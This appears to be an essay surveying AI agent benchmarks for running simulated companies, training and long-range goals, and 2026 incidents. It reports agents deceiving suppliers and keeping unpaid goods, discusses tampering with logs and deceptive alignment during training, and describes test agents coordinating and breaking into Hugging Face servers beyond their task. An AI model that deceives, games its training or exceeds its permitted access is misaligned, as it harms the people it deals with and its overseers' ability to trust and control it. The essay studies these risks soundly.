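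The project page for *CEO-Bench* (Chen et al., 2026) notes that one of Fable 5's three runs stopped because the model refused to continue, so Fable 5's bankruptcy may not have been a business failure. In the other two runs, Opus 4.8 sometimes answered requests that Fable 5 had refused, which means Fable 5 may not have earned the winning score entirely on its own.

Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were better than weaker models at forecasting their cash four weeks ahead. They also spent a larger share of their development money on particular groups of customers (88 per cent for Fable 5 and 51 per cent for Opus 4.8, compared with 11 per cent for Grok 4.20, which never lasted beyond day 59). These are only correlations across a handful of models. They suggest that better prediction helps an agent steer outcomes, but a four-week forecast is too short to test Barak and Edelman's argument that chaos limits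 foresight over years.

### The rules that beat every model

The company run by the fixed rules, without a language model, made $15.76 million. It charged $12, $25 and $55 a month for three subscription plans and spent $6,000 a day improving the product for one group of customers. From day 20, it also spent $750 a day on advertising to that group. It stopped this spending if cash fell to $100,000, and it bought more computing capacity when customers needed it. It did no market research and never changed its prices.

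The comparison between the agents and the winning rules was unfair to the agents. Chen and colleagues found these rules by trying 24 combinations of settings for the full 500 days, using the same random seed (the number that determines the simulator's chance events) as in the agents' runs. The winning rules therefore suited the specific chance events that the company would face. They also always used the most effective advertising channel, identified from a table that the agents couldn't see. An agent guessing at random would have spent only 20 per cent of its advertising money on that channel.

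People had chosen the rules' settings by running the company 24 times and keeping those that worked best, so they had in effect done much of the steering in advance. The agents had to learn about the market while spending the money. A fairer comparison would choose the rules on one set of seeds, let the agents practise on the same set, and test both on new seeds.

The rules' success also raises doubts about what the benchmark measures. Chen and colleagues wanted the simulation to require constant adaptation, yet a policy that hardly adapts can do very well in it. Barak would expect this, since he thinks simple rules work best over long periods. But the simulator's basic causes and effects stay the same for all 500 days, which favours fixed rules more than a real economy would.

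Chen and colleagues estimate that a company could earn up to about $2.2 billion, which would make Fable 5's best result less than 1 per cent of what is possible. They assume that the company wins and keeps every customer group at the highest price it would pay, subtract the costs, and multiply the result by 0.49 to allow for delays and other friction. But their plan requires starting ten research projects on the first day, at a total cost of $9.2 million, and NovaMind has only $1 million. They describe the figure as a rough estimate of the room for improvement, not a strategy anyone has carried out. Scores from experienced human managers would be a better comparison.

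### Is the long horizon the problem?

The length of the 500-day task does not seem to be the only reason agents fail at it. When Chen and colleagues told agents to maximise their cash after 50 days instead, none of the models they tested finished above its starting balance. The researchers concluded that most models are also weak at coordinating decisions towards a short-term goal.

I think this result is weaker evidence than it appears. A company with no customers has to spend money before it can earn any, and even Fable 5's best 500-day run was down to about $626,000 on day 30. Making a profit in 50 days may be impossible. If so, the best strategy would be to spend almost nothing, and every agent, however good, would finish a little below $1 million.

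When Chen and colleagues removed the competitor but kept the run at 500 days, the task became much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only model they used for this comparison. This is better evidence that the horizon isn't the whole problem, because it shows that at least part of the difficulty comes from a rival that keeps raising customers' expectations. The number of simulated days is also a poor measure of how much work a task involves, whereas the research group METR bases its time horizons on how long a skilled person would take.

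Performance also depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and controls what it remembers. Fable 5 did worse in Anthropic's Claude Code than in the researchers' minimal harness, and Sol did worse in OpenAI's Codex. Both took far fewer turns per simulated day in the commercial products, perhaps because those products' instructions are designed for software engineering. A low score may therefore reflect a poor harness rather than the model's limits, and the same model might do much better with a better harness.

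### Eight companies in one market

CEO-Bench has one company and a programmed competitor. In *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026), AI agents compete with one another. Eight simulated companies start with the same resources, including $500,000 each, and share a market for 500 days. Every seven days, the agents can change their prices, stock, advertising and other policies. They can see their own company's records and public information, but not their rivals' plans.

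A simulated customer chooses among the products on offer or buys nothing. If v measures how attractive an option is to that customer, the probability of choosing option i is

P(i) = exp(vᵢ) / Σ exp(vⱼ),

where the sum covers every option, including buying nothing. Suppose there are two companies, and their products and buying nothing are all equally attractive, so each has a probability of one third. If one company improves its product enough to double its exp(v), its share rises to a half, while its rival and buying nothing each fall to a quarter. Half of the company's gain has come from its rival, and the other half from people who would otherwise have bought nothing.

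Yan and colleagues score each company by its final cash plus the value of its stock, minus what the company was worth at the start. To measure how much difference an agent makes, they use matched replacement. They run the market once with the agent in charge of a company, then again with the same random seed but with a fixed set of rules in charge instead. The other seven agents stay in place and can adapt. This is close to rerunning a company's history under a different boss, which nobody can do with human executives.

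Three agents made money on average across 24 runs each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gained $116,900, GPT-5.6 Sol $98,400 and Qwen 3.8 Max $8,000. The fixed rules lost $47,300, and the other five agents each lost more than that. The worst, Doubao Seed 1.8, lost $434,900 on average and went bankrupt in more than a third of its runs. Astra's profit was about 23 per cent of the company's starting value, so it steered the company competently but not at a superhuman level.

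Sol lost to the fixed rules in CEO-Bench but easily beat those used by Yan and colleagues, possibly because they chose their rules in a separate search over 75 simulated markets, so the rules weren't fitted to the test's seeds. Fixed rules may also do worse against rivals that adapt to them. However, the search used markets with nine companies and the test used eight, so the chosen rules may not have been the best ones for the test. Claude Fable 5, which did best in CEO-Bench, didn't take part, so the results don't show whether Astra is better than it.

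The agents had very different effects on their rivals. When Astra replaced the fixed rules, its own company did $116,400 better and the seven others together did $350,300 better. When Sol replaced the rules, its own company did $131,600 better but the others together did $221,200 worse, so the whole market did nearly $90,000 worse. Sol spent more on marketing and capacity and took more orders. Astra kept cutting unneeded stock and capacity, and its rivals reduced their own spending by more than they lost in sales. Yan and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation, and the effects of individual agents on specific rivals were mostly unstable from run to run.

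Two agents can therefore be about equally good at making a profit while one leaves other companies better off and the other leaves them worse off. Neither agent had been told to help or harm its rivals, so this is a small example of ordinary competition causing harm without hostile aims.

### Keeping notes and making deals

Some failures come more from poor memory than from poor foresight. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain et al., 2026) gives agents $200,000 and a startup to run for a simulated year, during which they choose contracts and assign staff to them. About a third of the clients are dishonest and add work after the agent accepts a job, which makes the deadline almost impossible to meet. These clients offer to pay well, so the agent can identify them only by noticing that their jobs keep failing.

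Missing a deadline costs 35 per cent of the fee. If every job pays $100 and only the third that come from dishonest clients fail, an agent that takes any job will earn an average of 2/3 × 100 − 1/3 × 35 = $55 per job before wages, compared with $100 for an agent that avoids dishonest clients. But agents can see only their last 20 turns, so one that doesn't write down a bad client's name will soon forget it.

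Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the 12 models that ran simulated companies, with an average of $1.27 million at the end of the year. Two others passed $1 million, and seven finished with less than they started with. The best predictor of success was how much an agent used its notes. Failing to spot dishonest clients accounted for 47 per cent of bankruptcies. Developers might prevent many of these failures by giving agents better memory, without making the models any better at planning far ahead.

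Simulated vending machines provide a longer record of progress. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, February 2025) tested agents on stocking and pricing a simulated machine. Some models usually made a profit, but all of them had runs that went badly wrong, for example because the agent misread a delivery schedule. *Vending-Bench 2*, a harder version from Backlund and Petersson's startup, Andon Labs, gives agents $500 and a simulated year. Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. By late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515.

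Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000, roughly four times Astra's average. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* treats the $63,000 as the level of a skilled person, although it is not a score that anyone achieved.

These scores depend on what agents are willing to do as well as on how well they plan. Claude Opus 5 made up quotes from competitors in negotiations with suppliers and broke 11 truces with rival machines, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models deceived suppliers and that GPT-6 Sol, which averaged $14,428, kept goods it hadn't paid for. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 made less money but showed none of the deception the company had found in earlier Claude models.

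An honest agent may score badly because it turns down profitable tricks. The simulator may also make lying too profitable. Chen and colleagues criticise Vending-Bench because language models play the suppliers and can reward promises that no real supplier would believe. But dishonesty doesn't explain every difference in earnings, since Opus 5.5 deceived suppliers and still earned less than Opus 5.

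The benchmarks also rank agents differently. Opus 4.8 did far better than Opus 4.7 in CEO-Bench but worse in Vending-Bench 2. Fable 5 did best in CEO-Bench but made only about $5,700 in Vending-Bench 2, roughly half as much as Opus 4.7. If running a company were one general skill, and these tests measured it well, the rankings should be more similar. However, Astra came first in both CEO Arena and Vending-Bench 2, so the newest agents may be better at business in general.

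### Real shops

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs also let a version of Claude, called Claudius, run a real vending machine at Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Claudius lost money at first, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let the staff talk it into steep discounts.

In one trial, having a second AI agent supervise the shopkeeper did not prevent losses. In December 2025, Anthropic and the Wall Street Journal set up a kiosk in the newspaper's offices, with one Claude agent to run it and another to act as chief executive, and gave them $1,000. According to Futurism, the agents ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and lost their money. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) adds that reporters manipulated the shopkeeper into giving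 away all its stock.

The supervising agent didn't prevent any of this. It also ran on Claude, so it may have been open to the same kinds of persuasion as the agent it supervised. A single kiosk can't show whether a different model or a better-designed supervisor would have prevented it.

NovaMind's customers couldn't have ruined it this way, because they compare price with quality and negotiate by formula. None of them can invent a story about why the agent should hand over a games console. Real people create obstacles that a simulator's designers never thought of, and a broad capacity to steer outcomes includes the ability to cope with them.

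Andon Labs has since given a Claude-based agent called Luna $100,000, a credit card and a shop in San Francisco with two human employees. Rent alone is $90,000 a year. In September 2026, Slashdot summarised a local news report that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. Andon Labs says it opened the shop to learn what agents can handle, not to make a profit, but it presumably hoped Luna could attract customers.

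### Does a fixed list of tools test broad steering?

An agent in CEO-Bench can combine its 34 tools in an enormous number of ways, so its action set is large, but that set never grows. NovaMind can't raise money from investors, whereas a human founder with $1 million and no customers might start by looking for $10 million more. It also can't invent a new kind of product, and a single number represents the quality of its existing one. Unlike the person with a computer in *Steering systems*, the agent can use its earnings only to buy more of what was already for sale.

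A high score in CEO-Bench would show that an agent can steer outcomes for a long time in one uncertain domain, but not that it could do so in domains it hadn't prepared for. A low score doesn't rule out danger either, because an agent outside the simulator could hire an accountant, copy a successful business, or make money from something it does better, such as writing software.

Researchers could test breadth more directly by changing the problem partway through. On day 250, for example, NovaMind might lose its main product and have to enter another industry with unfamiliar tools. The fixed rules would presumably stop working, and an agent that recovered would provide evidence of breadth that the present scores can't.

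In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents come up with their own businesses and compete to make the most profit in the real world instead of a simulation. Eight of the businesses listed on its site had made 11 sales in total, and all eight had lost money, from $18 for a shop called Exhibit Volume to $503 for one that sells funeral programmes. New businesses often lose money, and these sums are too small to show how the agents would do with more time or capital. But so far, agents in these tests have made large profits only from simulated customers.

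## Whether training on narrow tasks produces broad steering

The agents that ran these simulated companies were language models trained largely on text, programming and mathematics. If such training also makes a model better at running a company, developers may be unable to build a superhuman programmer without also building a fairly good strategist. Fears about narrow skills and broad steering would then apply to much the same systems.

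Training a model on narrow tasks might make it better at tasks it wasn't trained on, and might also give it aims that extend far beyond the short tasks it practised. The first could easily happen without the second. A very capable general model that aimed only to fulfil the current request would be much less likely to take over than one that pursued the same outcome for years.

### A common factor in test scores

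AI models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured how similarly pairs of tests rank the same models. A correlation of 1 means two tests put the models in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73. The correlation was almost as high between tests of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding (0.68), as between tests of the same kind (0.79).

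Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a second analysis, which looks for the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. The best sum captured about half of it. Every test had a positive weight, and the weights were fairly even: 0.30 for a set of hard science questions, 0.23 for a set of real software problems and 0.19 for the hardest tier of a mathematics test. Models therefore differ mainly in how good they are at everything. (Many models had not taken every test, and Epoch AI filled the gaps using similar results, which may make the data look tidier than they are.)

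Psychologists call a pattern like this general intelligence. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the term refers to correlations between abilities, not to how many abilities someone has. Researchers don't agree on how strong the pattern is in AI. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two 2023 studies, one that found three separate factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and one that found only one. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models in *AI Cartography* and warn that the rankings are also noisy.

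Even a strong common factor wouldn't show that training on one skill improves another. Suppose developers work on two unrelated skills, and each year's models score 10 points higher on both than the previous year's. Individual models also vary by about 10 points on each skill, independently. The two scores are uncorrelated among models from any one year, but across six years of models the correlation is 0.74. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own figures, because models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

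Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce these scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and models improve at all of them only because customers want them and developers pay for the work.

A second, much weaker pattern in the scores slightly favours the contingent world. Some models are unusually good at using computers and completing office tasks but worse than expected at vision and advanced mathematics. This pattern is called "Claudiness" because the five models that fit it best were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and the extra skill apparently didn't carry over to mathematics. The pattern was only borderline significant. Epoch AI thinks the large sums that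 developers spend on specialised training data may be better evidence, because developers would have less reason to buy such data if one ability improved everything.

If training on narrow tasks tends to produce broad steering, Bengio's superhuman specialists would be hard to keep specialised. If breadth instead depends on what developers train for, they could leave out persuasion or hacking by not training for them. But they might still build broad systems, one skill at a time, because broad systems sell. The answer therefore affects whether developers can avoid building broad systems more than whether they will build them.

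### Jobs that offer too little training data

Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, argues that some jobs will require generalisation whichever tasks developers choose to train on. His example is a chief executive's job, which offers too little data to train on directly. An AI that does it well must therefore have learned most of what it needs from other tasks.

The studies of chief executives show the shortage, since even Quigley and Hambrick's sixty years of records covered fewer than 3,000 people. A coding model, by contrast, can attempt an exercise thousands of times in a day, and a program can mark each attempt. People, too, learn to run companies by generalising, mostly from school, junior jobs and dealing with other people.

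Ngo's argument shows how an AI would have to become a good chief executive, but not that any AI will. A third option is for developers to let models practise in simulators like CEO-Bench. That would provide as many company histories as developers could afford to simulate, but a model might learn how the simulated customers behave rather than anything about real ones.

### METR's time horizons

The best-known measure of progress on long tasks comes from METR. Its researchers give AI agents a set of tasks, mostly in software, and measure or estimate how long a skilled person needs for each. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each model attempts each task about eight times. METR then fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

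P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a person needs and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The remaining number, h, is the model's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. If h is 12 hours and β is 1, the model succeeds on 80 per cent of three-hour tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives horizons for both levels of reliability.

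The horizons have grown enormously. The figures below come from Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, except the last, which Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, takes from a report in The Information:

| Model | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours |
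| GPT-6 Astra | About a working week |

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Faisal puts the latest doubling time at 3.6 months. At that rate, models would go from doing a week's work to doing a year's work in about 20 months.

The recent values are very uncertain. METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could do most of the tasks and too few were hard enough to show where it failed. METR (2026) acknowledged this problem in January, when it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 long tasks. In May it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measure with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and the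 figure for Astra comes from that update.

METR's horizon measures how much work a task contains, not how long it takes to find out whether the work was good. A week-long programming task may come with tests that an agent can run every few minutes. Barak and Edelman would call that a short-horizon task, as they do designing a bridge, so the rising curve doesn't refute them. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work: a program can score every task, no other agents interfere, resources are seldom scarce, and few tasks carry severe penalties for mistakes. Running a company differs from METR's tasks in all four ways. Witkin concludes that the graph is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers or endanger people. That goes too far, since software is a large industry and an important part of AI research, but his objection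 has force against using the graph to predict skill at long-range steering.

The November update also included tasks that need more judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So models that could do a week of programming were not equally good at deciding what was worth doing. This looks more like the contingent world than the deep one, although two tasks at one date can't show how fast judgement is improving.

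Some evidence from inside AI companies supports the same conclusion. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents' time horizons are much shorter in OpenAI's and Google's records of real work than on METR's tasks. He adds that OpenAI's horizon at 80 per cent reliability grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's graph had predicted. Employees may give agents the most awkward jobs, which would make the agents look worse, but those jobs are also closer to steering a company.

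### Training signals over long periods

Barak and Edelman's essay contains three claims about whether training will produce long-range aims at all. They number them 4 to 6.

Claim 4 is that training signals may weaken exponentially as tasks get longer. In reinforcement learning, a system tries a series of actions and receives a reward at the end. If each action has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, the system will get through 100 actions in about 37 per cent of its attempts, but through 1,000 actions only about once in 23,000. Nearly every attempt at the longer task would then receive no reward, and the system would learn very little. AlphaZero avoided this problem because chess allows few moves and a program can return to an earlier position to try something else, which is impossible when running a company.

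This fits what has happened since 2022 fairly well. Reinforcement learning has produced large gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but developers find it harder to use where success is slow to appear or hard to define. Software is also more like chess than business because programmers can restore old files and start again. However, the exponential decline assumes that an agent can't recover from a mistake. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes can get through many more steps, and developers can reward partial progress.

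Claim 5 is that some powerful systems will come from training on short-term objectives. The main example is a language model that learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one). Barak and Edelman accept that such a system might later do long jobs and learn as it goes, but they expect it to get most of its abilities from training. A worker who reads ten pages a day takes in about 2 million tokens a year, and would need about 500,000 years to read the trillion tokens used to train a model. (Their essay mistakenly says 5 million years.) Developers have since added a lot of training on complete tasks, but most of those tasks would still count as short in the essay's sense.

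Barak and Edelman argue in claim 6 that a long-term goal will reliably emerge from short-term training only if it helps with the short-term objective, or is at least compatible with it. They imagine an AI programmer that also writes the tests for its own future work. It could write a faulty test, accept a score of 0 on the current task, and then score 1 instead of 0.8 on each of the next ten, for a total of 10 points compared with 8.8 for honest work. They think this worry is unfounded because training rewards each task separately, so a system that gave up points now for more points later would do worse in training.

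They support this with GPT-3. A model optimizing for the predictability of its whole output could repeat "blah" forever, since after the first ten or so another "blah" is almost certain. GPT-3 doesn't do this, because its training rewarded predicting human-written text one token at a time. This is decent evidence that a model doesn't automatically plan for its total score, but weaker evidence about a system capable enough to understand that it is in training, because such a system might have other reasons for scoring well.

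### How short tasks could select for long aims

Christiano's reply to the essay describes two ways in which long-range aims could arise even if nobody wanted them.

The first begins with a business that trains an AI to write code. Its managers could judge the code by reading it or by running it. Running it is usually more informative, so competition favours that method. But rewarding good results also rewards anything that makes results look good, such as altering logs or faking user reports. Suppose the managers discover some of this tampering months later and train the AI against it. The AI may learn not to tamper, or it may learn to avoid only the tampering that someone will eventually discover, which requires it to care about what happens months or years ahead.

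Christiano describes a group in which 5 per cent of systems have long-term goals and 95 per cent have short-term ones. The short-term systems tamper whenever they can, while the others wait. If each round of correction removes 90 per cent of the short-term systems and none of the others, the share with long-term goals rises from 5 per cent to 34 per cent after one round and 84 per cent after two. Real training adjusts a model instead of removing members of a group, but repeatedly correcting the faults people find can shift the model towards long-term goals in a similar way.

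Edelman objected that businesses would have to ignore the problem Christiano was describing. An AI that fakes reports harms the company that uses it, much as a dishonest employee does, and companies spend heavily on preventing fraud. Another commenter replied that the cheapest response to a visible fault is to train it away without asking why it occurred, and that later disasters would mostly harm other people. Edelman's point seems right for faults that soon cost the company money, but it is less reassuring about faults the company never discovers, which are the ones this kind of training would leave behind.

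Christiano's second mechanism, often called deceptive alignment, can occur without tampering. Suppose that partway through training a system has a long-term goal. It can pursue that goal later only if training doesn't change the goal, so it has a reason to do whatever training rewards. Almost any long-term goal would give it this reason, but among short-term goals, only something close to "score well now" leads to equally good performance. Trainers therefore can't tell from good scores which kind of goal they have produced, and claim 6 no longer offers much protection, because a great many long-term goals would lead a system to pursue the short-term objective during training.

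This argument counts possible goals, and training may not pick among them evenly. Edelman thought predictions about which goals training favours were more likely than not to be wrong. He also pointed out that the essay's second hypothesis requires *every* powerful AI to have long-term goals, so deception would have to happen very consistently. Christiano agreed that occasional deception would be much better, but thought people might still not be able to tell the deceptive systems from the rest. He put the chance of a significant problem at about 40 per cent for the first mechanism, which he called a wild guess, and 25 per cent for the second. Neither mechanism requires an AI to plan better than people do over long periods.

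### Is intelligence a package deal?

An older idea behind these exchanges is that problem-solving ability can't be kept in an intelligent system if the pursuit of goals is removed. Soares's claim that ability at long tasks goes with wanting things is one version of this idea. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argues that experience with neural networks counts against the idea.

Turner's evidence comes partly from looking inside networks. Researchers can strengthen or weaken one kind of behaviour by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal activity, while leaving most of its abilities intact. Turner says he predicted this and that a colleague who believed in the package expected the opposite. He also cites a network that learned to solve mazes. It contained several redundant representations of the goal square, though one might expect to find the goal in one place if training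 tends to produce a single goal with general machinery for reaching it.

If Turner is right, developers might be able to build a system that plans well and has a firm aversion to seeking power. He grants that even if tools without goals are technically feasible, agents might still outcompete them in the market.

One reply was that the old arguments concern AI far beyond today's systems and make no clear predictions about today's, so observations of current models can't count against them. Turner answered that a theory should lose credibility to a rival that predicts more. If one theory gave an observation a probability of 80 per cent and another gave it 40 per cent, the observation doubles the odds in favour of the first. This is sound, but it helps only if both theories are about the same thing. Christiano's second mechanism works only on systems that can represent the fact that they are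 in training, which a maze network can't do. Turner's examples are good evidence that ability and goals can vary independently in the networks of the early 2020s, and modest evidence about systems that can plan for years.

### Bias and variance in AI errors

A system might also fail to pursue any aim consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested for this by giving models the same question many times and separating two kinds of error. An archer whose arrows all land a foot to the left has a bias, while one whose arrows land all over the target has a high variance. In the simplest case,

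error = bias² + variance,

and Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as variance divided by error. If bias² is 0.04 and the variance is 0.12, the error is 0.16 and the incoherence is 0.12/0.16, or 75 per cent. A better model can be more incoherent. If bias² fell to 0.01 and the variance to 0.06, the error would be less than half as large, but the incoherence would rise to 86 per cent.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, software problems and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning, or with the number of actions in the software tasks. Hard questions take longer and might also produce more scattered answers, so they also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts was considerably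 more incoherent than the shorter half, though about equally accurate.

That comparison rules out differences between questions, but not every other explanation. A model may reason for longer on a particular attempt because it has already become confused. When the researchers told models to reason for longer, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, so longer reasoning may not itself make answers erratic.

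Model size had mixed effects. In the Qwen3 family, which goes up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), larger models were less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their incoherence stayed the same or rose, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, which suggests that they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

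Hägele and colleagues therefore expect advanced AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it consistently pursues a wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the technical meaning of "incoherence" is uninteresting and that the study shifts between that meaning and the ordinary one. One of the study's authors later agreed that the word had caused confusion, and said the experiments measure only how consistent errors are from one attempt to the next.

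An AI can steer consistently toward one outcome even when its methods and mistakes vary. An AI that always tries to obtain money but uses a different trick each time would seem highly incoherent to an observer who recorded its tricks, and highly coherent to one who recorded its bank balance. Similarly, a weak chess player always tries to win but loses in a different way every game.

Another critic asked about a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all its error would be variance, yet it would rarely make a mistake, and its "incoherence" would not protect anyone if it had harmful goals. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the study's authors, answered that having such a model would still put us in a much better position. He expects measured trends in the two kinds of error to predict the behavior of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. But the study measured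 bias as distance from the answer the researchers wanted, on tasks where the training objective matched that answer. The study says that where developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias could come to dominate as other errors shrink. Yudkowsky and Soares fear something close to this, and the results can't rule it out.

Variance is also easier to reduce than bias. Averaging several independent attempts divides the variance by the number of attempts and doesn't change the bias, and this pattern held for o4-mini's answers in groups of up to 32. In the earlier example, averaging four attempts would cut the variance from 0.12 to 0.03 and the incoherence from 75 to 43 per cent. Hägele and colleagues note that an agent usually can't average its actions, because it can't undo them. It could still compare several plans before acting.

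METR's results limit how erratic the newest agents can be. To finish half of all 40-hour tasks, an agent must avoid or recover from mistakes that would ruin the task in about 98.3 per cent of hours, if every hour is equally risky. Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025, and agents have since become much better at long tasks.

### Measuring goal-directedness

A model can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to tell these apart. They define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and calculate

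GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀),

where R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R* is the result it would get by using its abilities fully. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average. If a model could reach 17.5 cm by using its measuring skill fully but reaches only 16.5 cm, its goal-directedness is 1.5/2.5, or 0.6.

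To estimate R*, the researchers tested each part of the job separately. Measurements of the blocks were noisy, so a careful model would measure each block several times and average the results. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and built the towers anyway. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still fell short.

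High skill did not guarantee high goal-directedness in this experiment. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified set of towers, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan them. The models ranked in much the same order across tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. Both findings give Turner some support, since they suggest that developers could measure and adjust goal-directedness separately from skill. They also mean that a model that makes little effort now may have hidden abilities that a more goal-directed successor would use.

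The main tasks involved at most five blocks, none of the models was newer than early 2025, and the tests covered only goals that the researchers had stated. A model that measured too little may have been pursuing another aim it had learned in training, such as finishing quickly. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore combines tests of behaviour with attempts to read information about the goal from a model's internal activity. The agent it studied handled intermediate goals well, as it did changes that left a task equally difficult, but irrelevant objects that looked like goals affected its behaviour.

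### What erratic failures would mean

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on a system that returns to the same outcome after every obstacle. If advanced AI mostly fails erratically, it may not be such a system. An AI that lost track of its aim after a few hundred steps would be unlikely to keep control of the world. They could reply that it wouldn't cure cancer either, so developers would keep working until it stopped losing track. Erratic failure would then be a temporary stage, and accidents during that stage would be little evidence of how later systems would behave.

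If an AI's mistakes were independent of one another, requiring people to approve its actions would work better. A supervisor could catch such mistakes fairly easily by running the same request several times and looking for disagreement, a check that would miss a consistent bias. Approval would also be more urgent, because an erratic agent in control of a power grid could do great damage without pursuing any goal.

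An AI's inconsistency offers little protection against misuse when the attacker can tell success from failure and keep trying, because the attacker can discard the failures and use what works. An attacker who gets only one chance, or can't test a weapon before using it, benefits much less from retrying.

Erratic systems would probably slow gradual disempowerment, because a bank that can't predict its software's mistakes has a reason to keep its loan officers. But the delay might be short. A bank that makes a million small loans cares mostly about the average result, and random mistakes tend to cancel out in an average, so it might replace its loan officers well before it could trust the software with any single decision.

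## What AI agents did outside their assigned tasks in 2026

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could hack, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Within a month, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had reported smaller cases in which agents being tested targeted real organisations.

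In each incident, the agents had technical skill, kept trying after a task had gone wrong, and reached into something the task didn't include, such as another company's servers. People had also left some access open. Persistence and reach should matter most if the danger comes from broad steering, and skill and access if one narrow skill is enough to be dangerous.

### The attack on Hugging Face

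In OpenAI's test, ExploitGym, an agent is given a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to obtain a secret piece of text called a flag. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. It meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. To measure their full ability, it left out many of the safeguards included in the models its customers use.

The most detailed independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that an agent with an impossible task noticed other agents using the same internal store of software and left a request for help there. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents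 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents soon organised themselves. One that had a large computing budget handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts to others. Nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work that originated with this coordinator. Agents agreed on signals for claiming a job or asking others to wait, and began signing messages after one accidentally impersonated another. They also got in each other's way. One gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, then went ahead when none of them answered.

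On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face users' passwords and keys left exposed on the internet. Over the next three days, agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's technical report.

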